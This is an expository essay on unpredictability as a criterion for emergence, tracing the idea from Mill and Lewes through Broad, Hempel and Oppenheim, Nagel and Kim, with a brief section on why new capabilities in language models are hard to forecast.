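# Unpredictable novelty as a criterion for emergence, and what it means for forecasting new behaviour

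## Emergence and the test of prediction

In philosophy and the sciences, emergence occurs when a whole has a property that its parts lack and that seems new relative to them. Water is the standard example. Hydrogen and oxygen are both gases at room temperature, and hydrogen burns while oxygen keeps other things burning. When two atoms of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, they form water, a liquid that puts out most fires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence in general as combining dependence with autonomy. A tornado depends at every moment on the dust and debris in it, but people can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics.

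"New" is harder to define here. Many writers have explained it in terms of prediction, saying that a property is emergent if nobody could have predicted it. For water, this test combines two questions. The first is whether someone who knew all about hydrogen and oxygen, and about how their atoms are arranged in water, could deduce that water is a translucent liquid that boils at 100 °C. The second is whether anyone could have predicted these properties before any water existed. A chemist who derives a property of water from physical theory today has answered only the first question, because the derivation may rest on theories that nobody could have reached without long experience of water and other compounds.

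In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel supposes an object O that consists of elements a₁, …, aₙ standing to one another in a relation R. O is the whole, the elements are its parts, and R is their arrangement. In a water molecule, R is the bonds between the three atoms and the angle at which they meet. O has certain properties P, and the elements have properties of their own. Nagel stipulates that O with its properties P occurs when, and only when, the elements stand in the relation R. The arrangement matters as much as the parts. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. It also matters which whole is in question. Liquidity is a property of a very large number of water molecules, not of a single one, and the relevant arrangement includes how the molecules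 attract and slide past one another.

A property is not emergent merely because the whole has it and none of its parts does. A litre of water weighs a kilogram and no molecule in it does, but the weight is just the sum of the molecules' weights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* uses weight as an example of a property that is new to the whole but consistent with the view that wholes are nothing over and above their parts. The modern discussion began with an attempt to say how the other properties of water differ from its weight.

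### Mill and Lewes: when effects do not add up

John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), distinguished two ways in which causes act together. In the first, which he associated with mechanics, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Even when causes cancel out, as when a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, each still has its full effect. Mill called this principle the Composition of Causes. Where it holds, someone who knows what each cause does alone can calculate what any combination will do, including combinations that nobody has tried.

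The second way is the chemical one, and Mill's first example of it is water, in which he finds "not a trace" of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Sugar of lead does not taste like a sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. Two liquids, mixed in the right proportions, may turn at once into a solid. In such cases new laws, which Mill called heteropathic, replace the laws that governed the causes separately. He thought this explained why mechanics was a deductive science and chemistry was not: chemists had to try a new combination to learn what it would do. The same change of laws can come from a mere increase in quantity. He supposes that a certain amount of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. The difference between these effects does not correspond to any ratio between the amounts of heat.

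Mill was certain that the actions of a compound would never be the sum of the actions of its elements, but he qualified his claim that nobody can foresee them with the words "at least in the present state of our knowledge". He hoped that chemists would find a constant relation between the properties of compounds and those of their elements, so that they could predict what a new combination would yield before making it. Dalton's law of definite proportions already did this for quantities. So a property may fail to be a sum and still follow from the parts by some other rule. Mill was less hopeful about living things. He wrote that no knowledge of gelatine and fibrin could enable us to predict that a tongue made of them would taste anything.

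The word "emergent" came into the subject a generation later, from the English philosopher and critic George Henry Lewes. Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents* (1875), called an effect a resultant when one can trace in it what each component contributed. The orbit of a planet is a resultant of its motion along the tangent and its motion towards the sun. Resultants are sums or differences, and they are possible because the components are of one kind and share a common measure. An emergent comes from the cooperation of unlike things. Heat added to heat gives more heat, but heat added to various substances expands one, liquefies another and crystallizes a third, and we mostly cannot follow the process by which it does so. (Later usage is a little wider than Lewes's: a resultant property is one that follows from the properties of the parts by any known rule of combination, of which addition is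 the simplest.)

Lewes ties the label to the state of knowledge even more openly than Mill does. He says we may some day be able to express in a mathematical formula the process by which the gases become water, and until then we must regard water as an emergent. He accepts the awkward consequence that every real effect is strictly speaking an emergent, since nobody ever knows all the factors in a real event with complete accuracy, and that only idealized cases give pure resultants. The test therefore does not distinguish water from any other real effect. Lewes also switches between two complaints without saying so. One is that we cannot trace how the components produced the effect, which may remain true long after the effect is familiar. The other is that nobody "before experiment" could have discerned nitric acid in nitrogen and oxygen, which concerns what people could know before they had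 seen a case.

### Lloyd Morgan and Alexander: novelty in the history of the world

The second complaint became central for two British writers of the 1920s, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Samuel Alexander. Morgan was a zoologist and psychologist, and Alexander was a philosopher who had built a metaphysical system around the idea that the world develops in time. Both wanted to explain how life and mind arose in a world that once had neither. They rejected vitalism, the view that living things contain some extra force or directing principle. Achim Stephan, a later historian of the movement, lists as the first thesis of emergentism that systems with emergent properties consist solely of physical parts. But Morgan and Alexander also rejected the view that old material had merely been regrouped. They needed a way to tell real novelty from regrouping, and they used unpredictability as the criterion.

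Lloyd Morgan's *Lecture I. Emergence*, which opens his book *Emergent Evolution* (1923), treats emergence as the "incoming of the new" and counts the first appearance of each new kind of atom and molecule as a case. His example is carbon bisulphide, a compound of carbon and sulphur. Someone who knew the proportions in which the elements combine could have predicted its weight before any of it had formed. He says nobody could have predicted certain other properties before the first instance. After that instance, one can expect the same result in similar circumstances.

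He was aware of the obvious objection that we learn *all* properties, including weights, from experience. He answered by imagining three successive levels of events, A, B and C, where B involves a kind of relation not present in A, and C a kind not present in B. He argued that a being whose experience was confined to level B could not predict the properties of level C, because the relations that produce them would not yet exist.

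This argument needs a further premise, that the properties at level C cannot be worked out from B. An arrangement's properties may be predictable even if it has never occurred. Before the first molecule of carbon bisulphide formed, the bond between carbon and sulphur did not exist either, yet by Lloyd Morgan's own account the compound's weight was predictable. He more or less grants that the premise is needed. His claim that one could not foretell life from the fullest knowledge of physics and chemistry depends on life being emergent and not a summation, which he calls a hypothesis.

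Alexander's account is also historical. New qualities come into existence over time, when the processes of one level reach a certain complexity. In *The Order of Qualities*, Alexander (1920) says that we must accept them with "natural piety" because they admit of no explanation. In *Chapter X* of the same work, *Space, Time, and Deity*, he distinguishes a weak sense of novelty from a strong one. In the weak sense every event is new, since it has at least its own place and date. In the strong sense an event is new if it could not have been predicted. A being who knew only mechanical and chemical action could not have predicted life and would have had to wait for it to appear.

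Alexander tests the claim on the calculator imagined by the French mathematician Laplace, a mind that knows the complete state of the universe at some moment and computes the rest. He concedes that it could compute every future motion in space and time, including the vibrations that would strike a certain complicated group of motions on a certain morning. But unless it already knew what green, life and mind are, it could not predict that Alexander would see the green of his garden that morning. He argues that supposing it could predict everything means supposing that the universe is already complete, and so treating time as unreal.

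The garden example mixes the two questions. A calculator at work today that had never seen a colour would have the same trouble with green, however many green gardens there were, because the trouble concerns what follows from a physical description. Having to wait for life to appear is a different difficulty, about what one can know at a given date. Alexander uses each difficulty to support the other.

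### Deducing a statement and foretelling an event

To deduce a statement is to show that it follows logically from other statements. Whether it follows does not depend on who is asking or when, or on whether the event it describes has happened yet. Foretelling is something a person does at a particular time, before the event happens, with the evidence available then. Nagel points out that "predict" in the doctrine of emergence means "deduce". A defender of the doctrine can therefore accept that someone might foretell an emergent property by a lucky guess, since a guess is not a deduction.

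Foretelling a phenomenon and deducing it from a theory can each occur without the other. Babylonian astronomers foretold lunar eclipses from cycles in their records, without a theory of gravitation from which to deduce them. A chemist who has once seen hydrogen burn to water can foretell that it will do so tomorrow, even if nothing known about hydrogen and oxygen separately implies it. Conversely, scientists often deduce a phenomenon they did not foretell, because they devised the theory after the phenomenon was already familiar.

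Neither kind of unpredictability conflicts with determinism, the view that prior or underlying conditions fix everything that happens. Determinism is a claim about what conditions produce, not about what anyone can derive from a particular description of them. Nagel notes that many believers in emergent evolution held that the same elements in the same configuration always form the same type of compound. Some added indeterminism or purposive agents to the doctrine, but it requires neither. In 1925 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad defined emergent properties as those that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he too held that the parts and their arrangement completely determine these properties. Alexander concluded that determinism and prediction are "distinct ideas".

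### Nagel's two doctrines

Nagel distinguishes two doctrines that have been called "emergence". The first is about the hierarchical organization of things, and holds that higher levels have properties that cannot be predicted from the properties found at lower levels. The second is about the history of the cosmos. It holds that the present variety of things developed from a primitive stage that contained only simple, isolated elements, and that unpredictable novelties will continue to appear. Nagel insists that the two must be kept apart because, in his view, neither entails the other.

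We can call the two sides of this distinction "organisational unpredictability" and "historical unpredictability", though Nagel uses neither term. A property of a whole is organisationally unpredictable when one cannot use a stated theory to deduce it from a stated description of the parts and their arrangement. Something's first appearance is historically unpredictable when nobody could have foreseen it from the evidence and theories available beforehand. The second label is slightly narrower than Nagel's second doctrine, whose main claim is that things come into existence unlike any that had existed anywhere before. This temporal novelty is a matter of historical fact, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Philosophers also distinguish synchronic emergence from diachronic emergence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as novelty at a particular time and novelty that occurs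 over time. These terms draw roughly the same distinction without referring to prediction.

### Some terms from machine learning

Predicting new behaviour has also become a practical problem for people who build language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes the way such models acquire new capabilities as often difficult to predict, even for their developers. This is so even though developers can read all of a model's parameters, the numbers, often many billions of them, on which its behaviour depends. In a training run, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, the measure of which is called the loss. The random seed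 is a number that fixes the chance elements of the run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data, so runs that differ only in their seed generally end with different parameters. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of existing models to estimate the loss of another from its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. To test whether a model can do a particular thing, such as arithmetic or translation, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because loss is an average over a great deal of text, an accurate forecast of it may not be enough to predict the model's score on a given benchmark.

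## Organisational unpredictability: what cannot be deduced from the parts

C. D. Broad gave the most careful early account of organisational unpredictability in lectures at Cambridge in 1923. He asked whether chemistry and biology have laws of their own, or whether their laws all follow from those of physics.

### Broad's definition and his archangel

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, considers a whole that consists of constituents A, B and C in a relation R, and writes it R(A, B, C). His theory of emergence makes three claims about some wholes of this sort:

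1. All wholes with constituents of these kinds, in a relation of this kind, have certain characteristic properties.
2. A, B and C can also occur in other wholes, where the relation between them is of a different kind.
3. Nobody could deduce the characteristic properties of R(A, B, C), even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes that are not of the form R(A, B, C).

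Opponents of emergence, whom he calls mechanists, accept the first two claims and reject only the third. For common salt, the "complete knowledge" in the third claim covers sodium alone, chlorine alone, and other compounds of either, such as sodium sulphate and silver chloride, but not salt itself. If it included salt, the third claim would always be false, since anyone who had examined salt could state its properties.

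Broad argues that deducing how a whole behaves always requires a law of composition, which states how the separate behaviours of the parts combine, as well as a description of the parts and their arrangement. If one tap alone puts three litres a minute into a tank and another alone puts in two, it does not follow that both together put in five. If they draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. If one runs hot and the other cold, the water changes volume as it mixes. In mechanics, people overlook the law of composition because it is so familiar. Physicists have tested one rule for combining forces on many kinds of system, so someone who has never seen a clock can work out from a description how it will run.

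Chemists in 1925 had no comparable rule. Broad thought that, as far as anyone knew, the law connecting the properties of silver chloride with those of silver and chlorine was "unique and ultimate". He meant that it was neither an instance of one general law for all compounds nor the joint result of a law for silver compounds and a law for chlorine compounds. Chemists had to study silver chloride itself to find it. Broad did know of narrower regularities, such as that a certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen makes a compound acidic. But chemists had found these by comparing compounds, and could not have derived them from the elements alone.

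Such regularities make the third claim depend on how finely one sorts wholes into kinds. A chemist who has learned the rule about acids from vinegar can apply it to a newly made compound with the same grouping. The new compound's acidity is not emergent if every compound counts as a separate form, because the chemist learned the rule from a different form, but it may well be emergent if all compounds with that grouping count as one form.

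Broad uses the words "even in theory" to set aside two practical obstacles, which are that the mathematics may be too hard and that atoms are too small to see. He therefore imagines a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If the emergent theory of chemistry is true, the archangel must observe a sample of silver chloride to learn its properties, just as a chemist must. If the mechanistic theory is true, he can deduce that an electric discharge will make nitrogen and hydrogen combine, in a ratio of one atom to three, into a gas that dissolves readily in water.

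Even then he could not deduce that ammonia smells as it does. He could predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but he could not know that a smell would accompany them, let alone this particular smell, unless he had smelled ammonia or someone had told him.

Broad says he cannot give a conclusive example of emergence in chemistry or biology, because a failure to deduce some movement or reaction could always be due to ignorance of the fine structure or to weak mathematics. He has no such doubt about smells and colours. We can describe a motion that nobody has seen by giving its direction and speed, but nobody could form the concept of sky-blue by thinking about colour in general or about other shades.

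### Hempel and Oppenheim: emergent relative to what?

The phrase "even in theory" does not specify which theory. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the logical empiricists Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that asking whether a property is emergent makes sense only after specifying which theory is available, what counts as a part, and which facts about the parts one may use. Their definition of emergence includes all three.

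Whether a characteristic of an object is emergent depends on a theory T, a part relation Pt, such as "is a brick of" or "is a molecule in", and a class of attributes G. G may include relations between the parts as well as properties that each part has alone. Let D be a description of the Pt-parts of an object w that covers every attribute in G. The occurrence of a characteristic W in w is emergent relative to T, Pt and G if and only if T and D together do not entail that w has W.

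Suppose W is the volume of a brick wall, the parts are bricks, G contains only volume, and T contains the rule that the volumes of bricks add up. A thousand two-litre bricks, laid without mortar, make a wall of two thousand litres, so the volume is not emergent. If the parts are molecules instead, their volumes add up to less than the volume of the wall, because there is space between them. We can no longer deduce the wall's volume from the same T and G, so it is now emergent, though the wall has not changed. If we add the positions of the molecules to G and the necessary geometry to T, the volume stops being emergent.

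Connected batteries show how what can be deduced about a whole depends on G. Two 1.5-volt cells give 3 volts when joined end to end and 1.5 volts when joined side by side. If G contains only the voltage of each cell, the description D is the same in both cases, so no true theory could yield the right total from it. If G also contains the connections, the total follows from ordinary circuit theory. The example suggests a general way to prove that a property is emergent relative to a given G, by finding two wholes that differ in that property even though their parts have the same description.

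Hempel and Oppenheim illustrate the role of T with sarco-lactic acid, a form of lactic acid found in muscle. A solution of it rotates the plane of polarised light (light whose waves vibrate in a single plane). Suppose G includes the fact that the molecule has an asymmetric carbon atom, which is one bonded to four different atoms or groups. The rotation can then be deduced if T contains the law that a molecule with one asymmetric carbon atom makes its solution rotate polarised light; otherwise it is emergent relative to T. (The law holds only if the solution is not an equal mixture of the molecule's two mirror-image forms, whose effects cancel.) The rotation therefore stops being emergent when chemists add the law to their theory, even though the molecule and its description stay the same. If G leaves out the bonds, the rotation is emergent whether or not T contains the law.

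Even weight, the standard example of a resultant property, cannot be deduced from the parts without a theory. The weights of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom do not by themselves imply that a water molecule weighs their sum. People learned from experience that weights add, and according to relativity this is not exactly true.

Some of these ideas came from letters by the logician Kurt Grelling, whose objection explains why G needs a restriction. One property of hydrogen is that, suitably combined with oxygen, it forms a transparent liquid. A description that lists *all* the properties of hydrogen includes this one, and the transparency of water follows at once. The same reasoning applies to every property of every whole, so nothing would be emergent. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore require G to be non-trivial, meaning that its attributes must not logically entail that the parts would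 form a whole with the property in question.

Broad had already encountered this difficulty. He says we may either credit silver with innumerable "latent" properties, each of which appears only in the presence of some other element, or say that we lack the law of composition, and that the choice matters little. He avoids Grelling's trick with a different restriction, under which deductions may use only what one can learn about the parts in isolation or in other wholes.

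Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that emergence depends on what people know at a given time and is not an inherent trait of a phenomenon, so what is emergent today may not be tomorrow. On their reading, the claim that life is emergent means that no present theory of microstructure explains large classes of biological phenomena. They count the known laws that connect chemistry with biology as part of "present theory". Without those laws, they argue, the claim would be trivially true, because many biological terms do not occur in physics and chemistry. Paul Henle's definition, which they discuss in a note, does not refer to parts. It depends only on what earlier data and theories could predict, so it concerns historical unpredictability.

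### Nagel: only statements can be deduced

Nagel makes the point about missing terms the centre of his analysis. People speak of deducing the properties of water from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen, but a property is not the kind of thing that one can deduce. Only statements follow from other statements. To ask whether "water is translucent" follows, one must therefore list the premises, and if the words "water" and "translucent" occur nowhere in them, it does not follow. (Logic allows trivial exceptions. "Hydrogen is a gas" entails "hydrogen is a gas or water is translucent", but nobody learns anything about water from that.)

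Nagel's main example is the law of ideal gases, pV = Nkθ, where p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, k a constant and θ the temperature. If the gas consists of tiny, perfectly elastic balls that obey Newton's laws, and one adds a statistical assumption about their positions and velocities, one can deduce that pV = ⅔NE, where E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. Mechanics has no term for temperature, so deriving the gas law also requires the independent postulate that E = ³⁄₂kθ. Nagel says that the need for such a postulate is perhaps the central thesis of the doctrine of emergence.

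Understood in this way, the doctrine is correct, but it applies far more widely than its supporters wanted. Their standard example of something without emergent properties was a clock. Given a description of the clock's parts, mechanics predicts the motion of its hands, but not changes in its temperature or the magnetic forces that its moving parts may generate. Nagel argues that only arbitrary custom prevents us from calling these features emergent relative to mechanics, yet the theories of heat and magnetism explain them easily.

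He treats the archangel in the same way. Not even an archangel can deduce a statement about smells from a chemistry that has no terms for smells, because the rules of deduction are "the same for archangels as they are for men". He does not think smells are special, since mechanics cannot account for the electrical properties of matter either. For the same reason, Laplace's calculator cannot foretell the future in every detail if it starts from only positions, momenta and forces.

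The psychologist William McDougall, whom Nagel quotes, objected to emergence more bluntly. He wrote in 1929 that the failure to predict the properties of water probably only reflected ignorance of the nature of hydrogen and oxygen. If the two yield water, they presumably contain "the potentiality of forming water", and chemists who knew enough about them could have made highly probable predictions. Chemists had, after all, successfully predicted the properties of compounds they had never observed.

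Nagel replies that a claim of emergence concerns what follows from a given set of premises, so ignorance is irrelevant to it. When physicists learn more about the nature of hydrogen, they replace one theory of hydrogen with another, which does not change what follows from the first. Dalton's atomic theory did not explain valence, the number of bonds that an atom can form. The later electronic theory did, but valence still does not follow from Dalton's theory.

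This reply defends a weaker doctrine than the one McDougall attacked. He could accept that an old theory had failed to yield the properties of water. He denied that *every* theory of hydrogen and oxygen would fail unless it drew on the study of water, as Broad's third claim would imply. But McDougall's argument also has a gap, because the "potentiality of forming water" is Grelling's trivial attribute under another name and does not help anyone predict water from what hydrogen does elsewhere.

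### Can a property be emergent relative to every theory?

Strong emergence is the view that some properties of wholes cannot be deduced from the parts even in principle. *How causal is "circular causality"?* (2026) says its proponents hold that some higher-level phenomena are genuinely novel and irreducible to anything more fundamental. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also typically credit emergent properties with causal powers that the underlying physical structures lack, and hold that only laws of nature connect these properties to those structures. On that view, a world with the same particles in the same arrangement but without those connecting laws is conceivable without contradiction.

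The fact that emergence is always relative to a theory does not rule out emergence in this absolute sense. A believer in strong emergence can accept Hempel and Oppenheim's definition and claim that the property is emergent relative to every true theory T that people could establish without studying wholes of that kind. The claim needs this restriction because, if T could contain any truth, one could include in it the statement that wholes of the form R(A, B, C) have the property W, and then deduce W in one step. This is Grelling's trick, applied to the theory instead of the attributes.

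Hempel and Oppenheim guard against the trick in G but not in T, so they disagree with Broad about an important class of cases. Broad calls a law trans-ordinal if it connects wholes at one level with properties that their parts lack and that cannot be deduced from lower-level laws. Suppose biologists discover such a law for reproduction. On the 1948 definition, reproduction is no longer emergent relative to a theory that includes the law. Broad would say it is as emergent as ever, because biologists could find the law only by studying living things. The relativity thesis is therefore right about emergence as Hempel and Oppenheim define it, but it does not settle Broad's question of whether the world contains trans-ordinal laws.

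It does raise a problem of evidence. Nagel asks how anyone could know that no future theory will permit the deduction. Broad has no answer for chemistry or biology and does not claim to have one.

Hempel and Oppenheim also complained that belief in absolute unpredictability encourages resignation. Broad had replied to a similar charge by pointing out that chemistry became a large and exact science before anyone thought of the electron, and that in his day even chemists who accepted the electronic theory could hardly use it. *Brute Facts about Emergence* (2018) addresses the more philosophical side of the complaint. A brute fact is a contingent truth that has no explanation, and the essay argues that emergentism becomes considerably more plausible if we relax the principle that everything has a sufficient reason. Relaxing it removes an objection to trans-ordinal laws, but gives no reason to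 think that any particular law is trans-ordinal.

### The chemical bond and the decline of British emergentism

Chemistry was the emergentists' favourite example, and soon after Broad's book physicists began to explain it. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied quantum mechanics to the hydrogen molecule, which has two nuclei and two electrons. The only forces in their calculation are the electrical attractions and repulsions that also operate inside a single atom. When two hydrogen atoms approach, each electron can spread over both nuclei. If the electrons' spins are opposed, the energy of the pair falls below that of two separate atoms, so the atoms stay together until something supplies the difference. The bond length is the distance at which the energy is lowest. The first results were rough, but the calculation used no basic laws that came from studying molecules.

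By Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, the bond was emergent relative to the physics of the early 1920s but is not emergent relative to quantum mechanics. By Broad's definition, it was never emergent. People merely lacked the law, so McDougall's charge of ignorance was fair in this case.

McLaughlin (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, attributes the movement's end to this episode. He reads the emergentists as believing in configurational forces, which would arise only when particles were arranged in certain ways and would add to the fundamental forces of physics. He considers this idea coherent but false, and thinks that quantum mechanics and the discoveries it made possible, rather than philosophers' arguments, probably ended the movement.

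Hilbert and Sartenaer reject this now-standard history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They searched the literature of the period and found no text that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, but many that treat the two as supporting each other. In 1926 the entomologist W. M. Wheeler listed quantum theory among the signs that scientists increasingly recognised emergence. Niels Bohr, whose model of the atom McLaughlin cites, wrote in 1933 that the existence of life was an elementary fact that could not be explained. Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute emergentism's decline to philosophical criticism, above all from the logical empiricists, who objected that the doctrine was incoherent, that either everything or nothing counted as an example of it, and that its advocates told people to accept emergent qualities without explanation.

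Hilbert and Sartenaer have better evidence about what changed people's minds, since McLaughlin cites very little from the time. They deliberately leave aside his other claim, that the doctrine is false. Quantum mechanics did undermine the example of the chemical bond, whether or not anybody noticed at the time. It was less clear how much further the theory reached. As late as 1958, the philosopher Herbert Feigl called the reduction of biology to quantum physics a "risky and speculative guess".

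Seifert (2022) reports in *Open questions on emergence in chemistry* that some philosophers still defend strong emergence in chemistry, mainly for the structure of molecules. The best-known argument is Robin Hendry's. Ethanol and dimethyl ether consist of the same nuclei and electrons, so they have the same full Hamiltonian, the quantum-mechanical expression for their energy. To calculate the properties of either, chemists normally put in the approximate positions of the nuclei by hand. Hendry infers that a molecule's structure is something over and above the quantum-mechanical system, and that it acts on the molecule's constituents.

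In Hempel and Oppenheim's terms, this is the case of the two batteries. Relative to a G that lists only the particles and their charges, ethanol's structure is emergent, because dimethyl ether fits the same description. But Broad and Nagel both allow the premises to include the arrangement of the parts, and once they do, the deduction no longer fails. The Hamiltonian is also not a complete quantum description, since a system with one Hamiltonian can be in many different states. *The strong emergence of molecular structure* adds the objection that, even if the quantum description at one moment does not determine what happens next, Hendry would need a separate argument to show that the chemical structure does.

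### Kim's model of reduction and conscious experience

Quantum mechanics has no term for "liquid" either, which again raises Nagel's problem of how to get from statements about electrons to the statement that water is a liquid. Nagel's solution was to add a postulate, as with temperature. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought this conceded too much. An emergentist can welcome a postulate that merely asserts a connection between two levels, because it may be one of Broad's trans-ordinal laws.

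Kim's alternative, in *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), has three steps. The first is to define the property by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it does. A liquid, for instance, flows to fit its container while keeping nearly the same volume. The second is to find the physical structure that plays this role, which for water is molecules that attract one another but can slide past each other. The third is to use physical theory to explain how the structure plays the role. No further law of nature is then needed to connect the levels, because anything that plays the role is a liquid by definition. On this model, a property is emergent if the first step fails because no description of a causal role captures what the property is.

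Ammonia's solubility passes this test, and so does part of its smell. The ability to tell ammonia from other gases by sniffing and the tendency to recoil from it are causal roles, and physiologists can look for the nerves that fill them. But Kim held that felt qualities, which philosophers call qualia, cannot be defined by their causes and effects, and what ammonia smells like to the person sniffing it is one of these. If he is right, Broad's example was better than Nagel allowed, because the archangel could deduce ammonia's solubility from physics given a new definition of "soluble", but could not deduce the felt smell under any definition.

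Defenders of strong emergence today rely mostly on conscious experience, which David Chalmers, in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), says is the one clear instance. He argues that a creature physically identical to a human being but without experience seems conceivable without contradiction. If so, a complete physical description of a person does not entail that the person feels anything, and additional laws must connect brains with experience. Even McLaughlin, who thinks that vital and social forces are fictions, treats consciousness somewhat separately. He counts a mental property as non-emergent if it can be analysed functionally, which leaves open how to classify those that cannot.

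Physicalists, who hold that physical facts completely determine all the others, reply in two ways. Functionalists dispute the exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their view, pain is a state that certain injuries cause and that causes certain behaviour, and some physical process always plays that role. Other physicalists grant that nobody can deduce the feeling from a physical description, but they attribute this to our concepts. A person may have two unconnected concepts of one process, one learned from neuroscience and one from having the experience, and be unable to reason from the first to the second even though both describe the same thing. On this view the archangel does fail to deduce the feeling, but that proves nothing about what exists. Logic alone does not settle whether such a failure is evidence that physical facts leave something out.

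Strong emergence also faces the causal exclusion argument, which Kim directed at emergentists in general. If every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, then the changes in the nerves are enough to make someone recoil from ammonia, and the felt smell contributes nothing to the recoil. Emergentists can accept that experience has no effects, or they can say that physical causes are sometimes insufficient. Strong emergentists usually choose the second option, which commits them to the claim that some events in the brain do not follow from the physical laws that hold elsewhere. Physiologists could in principle test that claim.

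## Historical unpredictability: what could not be foreseen before it first happened

What people can foresee depends on when they are asked, unlike what can be deduced from a description. To judge whether anyone could have foreseen something, we need to know when it first happened and what people knew just before. Even then, calling it "historically unpredictable" may mean that it had never happened before, that nobody foresaw it, that nobody could have foreseen it from the evidence then available, or that nobody could have foreseen it from any evidence.

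Some of these claims are true of nuclear fission and others are not. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons, and could hardly believe it. The splitting of uranium nuclei was not new, since a few nuclei in any lump of ore split spontaneously and had done so long before anyone studied them. But almost nobody had foreseen the result. Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that bombarded nuclei might break into large pieces, but she offered no calculation and physicists ignored her. Within weeks of the discovery, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid and comparing the masses of nuclei. The model and the data were already in the literature, so a physicist could have predicted the result in 1937, but not in 1930, when nobody had yet detected a neutron. According to standard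 quantum theory, no evidence could allow anyone to predict exactly when a particular nucleus will split spontaneously.

Of these claims, "historical unpredictability" refers only to the claim that what happened could not have been predicted from the evidence available at the time. This is harder to establish than the claim that nobody foresaw it, because people can overlook what their evidence supports. One has to show that no reasoning available to them would have led to the prediction.

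### What counts as new

Whether a property is new in time is separate from whether it can be deduced, as two of Nagel's examples show. Nobody can deduce from geometry that bodies have weight, but there is no reason to think that bodies acquired weight after they acquired shapes. The young Earth was too hot for liquid water, so ammonia dissolving in water was once a new event, but it might still be deducible from a theory of atoms.

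The fullest attempt to say what can be new came from the American philosopher and historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy, in *The Meanings of ‘emergence’ and Its Modes* (1927). He was attacking the old maxim that there cannot be more in an effect than in its cause. Lovejoy compares the present state of the world with some earlier phase and says that emergent evolution has taken place if the present contains at least one of the following, which the earlier phase lacked:

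1. Changes of a familiar type, such as motion, that happen in ways the earlier laws could neither describe nor predict.
2. New qualities in things that already existed without them.
3. New entities that lack some essential attributes of the earlier ones and have distinctive attributes of their own, over and above a new configuration.
4. Events or processes of an irreducibly different type.
5. A larger number or quantity of some basic kind of thing, where the extra did not come from outside the system.

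Only the entry about laws mentions prediction. The last entry does not require a new kind of thing, since more of an existing kind would count if it came from nowhere. That makes sense as a reply to the maxim about causes, but it moves the list some way from what Lloyd Morgan and Alexander had in mind.

Nagel's objection to the list is that words such as "quality" and "process" are too vague to determine when two qualities or processes are the same. A square standing on one corner looks different from the same square resting on its side. Suppose nobody had ever stood a square on its corner before. If the first person to do so did not create a new property, it is hard to say what makes a property new. If they did, almost every change creates one, because almost every situation combines old traits in a pattern that has never occurred before. Emergence then "barely escapes collapse into the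 trivial thesis that things change". The word "essential" does not help, since which attributes are essential depends on the inquirer's interests. Nagel did not consider these difficulties fatal, but he thought they called for a more careful definition than the doctrine's supporters usually gave.

Two earlier critics doubted that novelty makes emergence special. *Emergence is not ordinary change*, an introduction to a 1929 paper by the American philosopher Charles Baylis, describes his example of moving a book from one shelf to another. The move creates a new pattern on one shelf and destroys an old one on the other, and whether we call that a gain or a loss is a matter of choice. In 1939 W. T. Stace added that every effect differs from its cause in some respects and resembles it in others, so calling a change novel mostly means that it strikes us as rare. The introduction says both men beg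 the question, because they start by treating emergence as ordinary change and then find nothing special in it. It argues that emergentists meant a kind of change whose results are unpredictable and irreducible. That is a fair account of their view, but it concedes the critics' main point, because unpredictability now distinguishes emergence from moving a book, and novelty adds very little.

It would be hard to show that a law itself is new. Suppose measurements showed that light travels more slowly now than it did in prehistoric times. The law may have changed, or the speed may always have depended on something that has since changed, such as the positions of the galaxies, and that physicists had left out of the law. Nagel expects most scientists to prefer the second explanation. He also argues that no one could have evidence that *all* laws are changing, because we reconstruct the past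 from present traces using laws that we assume have stayed the same. He finds the idea of new laws most plausible in a modest form, in which new combinations of matter behave in new ways. Chemists have made substances that, as far as anyone can tell, had never existed before, and these react with other substances in their own distinctive ways.

### Henle's definition and the simplest hypothesis

The American philosopher Paul Henle defined emergence entirely by unpredictability. In *The status of emergence* (1942), he calls a characteristic emergent if its appearance forces people to revise the simplest theory that connects all the characteristics nature had exhibited until then. Hempel and Oppenheim paraphrase him as saying that a phenomenon is emergent if people could not have predicted it from the data they had before it occurred, using the theories they accepted at the time. Henle did,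 however, require a new form, so the next car off an assembly line does not count, because it is only new matter in an old form.

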